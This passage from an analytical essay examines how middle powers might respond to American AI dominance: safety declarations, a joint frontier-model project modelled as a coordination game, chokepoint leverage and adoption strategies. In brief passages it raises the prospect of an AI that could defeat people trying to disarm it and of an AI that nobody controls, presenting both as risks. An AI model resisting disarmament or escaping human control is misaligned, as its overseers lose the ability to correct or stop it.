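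Britain, France and Japan did sign the next text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of test methods and results, and faster reporting of incidents. Developers also commit to having a way to shut down models under their control. The first published version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the next day, lists nine and adds "verification" to the urgent priorities.

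Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed the declaration, so it is hard to read as an attempt to counter American AI. It could still make governments less dependent on a company's word for what its model can do, if they share evaluation methods.

Canada and Germany have gone furthest in joint spending. In February 2026 they launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to expand research and fill skills gaps (CityNews' *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* (2026)). In September they promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is trying to build AI without goals of its own (Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026)). Both governments also backed a merger between the Canadian AI company Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. On 29 October Canada invested 1.6 billion Canadian dollars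 in Cohere, and Nvidia was among the other investors, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).

The next day Canada joined EuroHPC, so its researchers can apply to use the JUPITER supercomputer. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada is planning its own C$890 million public supercomputer and might link it to the European network. Canada has also suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate AI models internationally, similar to the board that monitors global finance.

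Funding for Cohere, LawZero and the supercomputer totals about 2 billion US dollars. The four largest American spenders plan to spend about that much per day, combined, in 2026.

### What a frontier project would take

Leicht's joint frontier project is the most ambitious proposal. He argues that governments would have to fund it because capital markets in the middle powers are too shallow, and that no single government could afford it. He also expects the United States to use trade and security cooperation, as well as AI policy, to resist the project, and only a bloc could withstand that pressure.

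Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. The EU would bring most of the money and industry, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later, but doubts that any of them would join reliably now because they need American security guarantees so much. He says readers may take the essay either as a plan or as proof that nobody will ever carry it out.

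Any price for such a project is a guess, but 500 billion dollars over four years is a reasonable working figure. That is 125 billion a year, or about two-thirds of what each of the four big American companies plans to invest in 2026, on average. It is also about half a per cent of the combined annual GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. The European allies and Canada have raised core defence spending by about that share of GDP since 2024, so the sum is large but not absurd.

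Money may not be enough, however. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI both had the chips and the cash, but Leicht points out that xAI has been renting computing power to Anthropic and that Meta's AI laboratory has struggled with internal quarrels. He concludes that even firms close to the frontier see little commercial value in coming second, so a government would have to want the model for strategic reasons and accept the losses.

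The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposed a cheaper plan before the AI summit in India in February 2026. Its paper *Capability club* proposes that the EU start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research into new kinds of AI, such as systems that understand the physical world, in the hope that today's methods soon reach their limits. They would give one another access to their data centres in return for a contribution, and offer their AI to poorer countries that otherwise have to choose between American and Chinese products.

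The club needs no single enormous payment, but it depends on someone finding a cheaper route to frontier AI and on the EU building the gigafactories it would share. Neither has happened yet. ECFR expected cooperation to begin with development because most middle powers had little interest in joint regulation. Instead, it has begun with safety, with two declarations in two months and very little shared computing. Canada's entry into EuroHPC is the closest thing to the club so far.

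### All or nothing

In the NATO model, every extra unit of defence is worth something, so the largest ally buys a lot of it even if the others contribute nothing. A frontier project differs from ordinary alliance spending because four-fifths of one may be worth almost nothing, since that would produce a model somewhat behind the best, and Chinese developers already release such models for free.

Suppose the project costs 500 billion dollars and has five possible members, each of which values the finished model at 150 billion. Only members that pay may use it. Together they value it at 750 billion, so it is worth building. If each pays 100 billion, each gains 50 billion. No member has a reason to withhold its payment, because the project would then be short of money and the member would lose its 50 billion gain.

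But if nobody is paying, no member has a reason to start. One contribution of 100 billion builds nothing, and a member that paid the whole 500 billion would get only 150 billion in value. Everyone paying and nobody paying are both stable outcomes, so five sensible governments could go on paying nothing indefinitely, even if all of them would prefer that everyone paid.

A government would also have to be very confident in its partners. Suppose it must pay 100 billion before it knows whether the other four will pay, and loses the money if any of them does not. If it thinks each of the others will pay with probability *q*, independently, all four pay with probability *q*⁴. Paying makes sense only if the expected benefit, 150 × *q*⁴, is more than 100. That requires *q* to be above 90 per cent, and few governments can be that sure that each of four other parliaments will approve the money.

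A government risks nothing by pledging first if its commitment becomes binding only once enough others have joined. The members could put their money into a joint account that returns it unless pledges reach 500 billion by a fixed date, or they could sign a treaty that takes effect only when countries covering the full cost have ratified it.

Refunds help members to join, but to stay, members need to have something to lose by leaving. Leicht suggests committing most of the funding, talent and infrastructure at the start. If each member had already paid 60 of its 100 billion and would forfeit it by leaving, staying would cost another 40 billion and bring in 150 billion. The gain from staying would be 110 billion, compared with 50 billion if the member had not yet paid anything.

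The difference matters because the leader will try to split the group. The table shows what each remaining member would pay and gain if others left and the rest covered the shortfall, both before the members have spent anything and after they have spent half the money. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and gains exclude money already spent.

| Members left | Payment each, before the start | Gain each | Payment each, at the halfway point | Gain each |
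|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 167 | −17 | 83 | 67 |
| 2 | 250 | −100 | 125 | 25 |
| 1 | 500 | −350 | 250 | −100 |

Before the project starts, the leader can draw one member away with an offer worth slightly more than 50 billion. The other four would then gain only 25 billion each, so a second offer of a little over 25 billion would end the project. The leader would have stopped a 500-billion programme for about 75 billion. At the halfway point, it would need to win over four members, at a cost of about 280 billion. The project is therefore easiest to stop while ministers are still discussing it.

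Threatening a member with a tariff that would cost it more than it expected to gain from the coalition would work as well as a bribe. Bribes might also cost the leader very little, since the obvious one is access to its own models, which its companies want to sell anyway. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on Britain to refuse.

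But a promise of access is only as reliable as the leader making it. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the June order. Each such episode makes the next American offer less tempting and the coalition easier to hold together.

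The example is optimistic in assuming that the model will work. Members should pay only if they put the project's chance of reaching the frontier above two in three. At 60 per cent, each would expect a benefit of only 90 billion for its 100 billion. The members are also far from equal, because the EU would have to supply most of the money in Leicht's core group. If the EU valued a frontier model at more than 500 billion, it could build one alone and the bad outcome would disappear, but its 27 governments would first have to solve the same problem among themselves.

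### Machines, memory and a threat to sell to China

Middle powers could instead use what the leader already needs from them. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) reports that British lawmakers and officials are drawn to the idea of pooling countries' separate strengths, and gives ASML's chipmaking machines as an example. South Korea has a comparable position in memory chips.

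A country gives up almost nothing by holding this kind of leverage, but it could lose a great deal by using it. A Dutch embargo would also hurt Taiwan before the United States. Nvidia has its most advanced chips made mainly in Taiwan, so ASML would have to refuse machines, spare parts or engineers to Taiwanese factories to hurt American AI companies. The machines already in those factories would keep working until they needed servicing. A South Korean embargo on memory would take effect sooner, because chipmakers need more of it for every AI chip they make. However, the American company Micron also makes memory, and South Korea depends on American troops to deter North Korea.

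Unlike in the frontier project, a government with a chokepoint can do damage without waiting for four others. But it alone would suffer the retaliation, while any concession it won for all middle powers would benefit countries that had risked nothing. It would be tempted to use its chokepoint to bargain for access only for itself. To bargain as a bloc, the other countries would need to promise the Dutch compensation for American tariffs, and the Dutch would need to promise not to settle separately.

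Winter-Levy and his co-authors think supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost any technological future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. They advise governments to look for it before they know which future will arrive.

An essay from Forethought, a British research organisation, proposes a strategy based on such leverage. It starts from the prospect that American companies will develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could then dominate everyone else economically and militarily. It advises middle powers against training their own frontier models because they are too far behind. Instead, it argues, they should help the United States stay ahead of China and insist in return on access to the best models, both on equal commercial terms and for their armed forces.

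To hold the United States to that bargain, they would host data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, use the models so widely that cutting them off would cost the companies a lot of revenue, and buy large stakes in those companies. They would also build a relationship with China and threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington refused them access. The essay concedes that this is far outside what governments would now consider. Later they might demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke its word.

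The second stage prepares for the possibility that middle powers lose their leverage. While they still have some, they would demand that any American superintelligence be designed to refuse orders to attack them or take away their sovereignty. The United States could grow as rich as it liked but could not conquer anyone. This would bind the United States much more tightly than the institutions Ikenberry described, because a president can withdraw from an institution.

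The restriction may be too tight. The author admits that it means little if the United States can retrain the AI, replace it with a newer one, change the law or bomb the data centres it runs on. To rule all of that out, Americans would have to hand political and military power to a machine permanently, which they might reasonably think insane. Foreign inspectors could not verify the restriction by examining the AI's training, because they would need to know whether it could defeat people trying to disarm it. The author expects at best a gradual transfer of control. As a more modest first step, allies could demand to see the rules that govern AI systems in the American government.

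In the first stage, allies would have to support the United States against China while convincing Washington that they might change sides. Japan or Poland could hardly make that threat believable while relying on American forces for protection. The plan also works best in a close race, when Washington needs every ally it has. If the United States were far ahead of China, it would have less reason to offer allies benefits in return for their support. In the terms used for earlier cases, the first stage is mostly bandwagoning in exchange for benefits, with China as a weak hedge.

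### Buying the leader's AI and using it well

Leicht himself thinks most countries should first try something less dramatic, which is to adopt foreign AI well. He and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, have argued that countries would gain more from this than from building their own. Few countries that grew rich on electricity had invented the dynamo. Similarly, whether a model shortens waiting lists matters more to a hospital than who trained it.

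The argument depends on who keeps the gains from AI. Forethought argues that much of the benefit will go to countries that own no frontier model if two conditions hold. First, AI companies must capture only a small part of the value their models create, which is plausible if several of them compete on price and if the models are useful only in combination with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands. Second, most of those factories, people and suppliers must be outside the United States, as they are today.

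Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses use AI, according to AP, so there is plenty of room to adopt more. A country in that position could probably gain more from training managers than from a somewhat better model. The cost is also small and doesn't depend on what other governments do, so the all-or-nothing problem doesn't arise.

Adoption makes a country more dependent. The essay argues that heavy use would protect customers because a company would lose so much revenue by dropping them. But in June the order came from the American government, which does not depend on Anthropic's sales, and a country whose hospitals and banks run on a foreign model has more to lose than the company selling it. Adoption is a good policy if access is safe, but it is much riskier if Washington controls access and changes its mind, unless the country has a fallback.

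Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a middle power should choose between these strategies based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. These two factors give four scenarios. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Companies have learned to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, American chip controls hold, and Washington restricts the best systems. The table places the other three scenarios based on what their names suggest.

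| | Large gap between the best AI and cheap alternatives | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

A frontier project makes most sense in the left-hand column, though it is most difficult in the top left, where the frontier advances fastest. In the right-hand column it would waste money. Leicht and Ball's advice suits that column best, since a country that loses access can switch to a model nearly as good. The Carnegie paper acknowledges that the scenarios are not equally likely, because the heavy spending on chips that speeds up progress may also widen the gap.

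### Would a runaway lead provoke balancing?

Balance-of-power theory should predict the strongest reaction in Chokepoint World, and there are good reasons to expect one. States have often tolerated a stronger power because they thought its lead would fade. An AI leader's advantage might not fade if its models did the research for the next generation of models, so a government that could live with dependence for ten years might not accept it permanently. If the leader also cut off foreign customers' access without warning, even friendly governments would have a reason to act.

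A larger American lead in AI would give other governments more to fear, but it would also make them more dependent on the United States. The more useful American AI became, the more it would hurt to lose it, and the more Washington could ask for in return for not withdrawing it. The same governments also rely on American forces or intelligence. It isn't obvious whether their fear or their dependence would grow faster.

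Governments may also notice too late, because of what Leicht called the awareness gap. The September call partly addresses this, because an institution that convened states whenever a model crossed a threshold would alert them.

Even an alarmed government needs time to build computing capacity. Japan's Noetra expects to switch on its main computer two years after winning its subsidy. The length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has been doubling about every four months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). At that pace, it would grow 64-fold in two years. If the leading model could do 16-hour tasks when the coalition started building, it would be doing tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, when the coalition's computers were switched on. At the seven-month doubling time that METR, an American organisation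 that tests AI, found for 2019 to 2025, the increase would be about elevenfold.

These figures are a reason to worry about timing, but they are a poor measure of national power. A country whose AI can work on its own 64 times as long does not have 64 times the army, income or influence. The measurements come mainly from software tasks, and METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable. The trend could also slow, and the coalition could adjust its plans as it went by buying newer chips and copying newer methods.

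Copying is the main reason to think that no lead will become overwhelming. If Chinese open-weight models stay about eight months behind, they are two doublings behind on this measure, or a factor of four, compared with a factor of 64 for a coalition that started from nothing and learned nothing along the way. Slow adoption narrows the gap further, because a model that few businesses use adds little to the leader's wealth. On that view, the leader would have a valuable advantage but could not use it to subdue other states, and most of them would not need to balance against it. The argument fails if laboratories find a way to prevent copying, or if the advantage comes from something that doesn't need wide adoption, such as breaking into an enemy's military networks.

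There may be a period in which states are frightened enough to act together and still strong enough for it to matter. Until it begins, the lead looks harmless to them, and once it ends, they have nothing left to threaten the leader with. Wohlforth's explanation for why no coalition formed in the 1990s, that nobody could close the gap, would then apply even more strongly. Forethought similarly argues that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait. If AI progress is fast, this period could be shorter than one EU budget cycle.

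States that miss the chance to build a joint counterweight can still side with the likely winner. Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, call this the "Vassal's Wager". They assume that AI will largely automate AI research, that this can give one state an overwhelming advantage over all others, and that no international agreement stops the race. Under these assumptions, a middle power can neither compete nor force the superpowers to stop. If it sides with one of them, its security depends on that patron winning without a catastrophic war, keeping control of its own AI, and respecting the weaker country's sovereignty when nothing obliges it to. If each of these conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed about half the time.

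The first two dangers, a war between the United States and China and an AI that nobody controls, would threaten a middle power whichever side it took. Membership in a joint frontier project would not protect it, and another competitor might make either danger more likely. Only the last condition, the patron's restraint, gives a middle power a reason to prefer its own model to the wager. The others are reasons to want the race slowed or supervised, which the governments that signed in September have at least begun to ask for.
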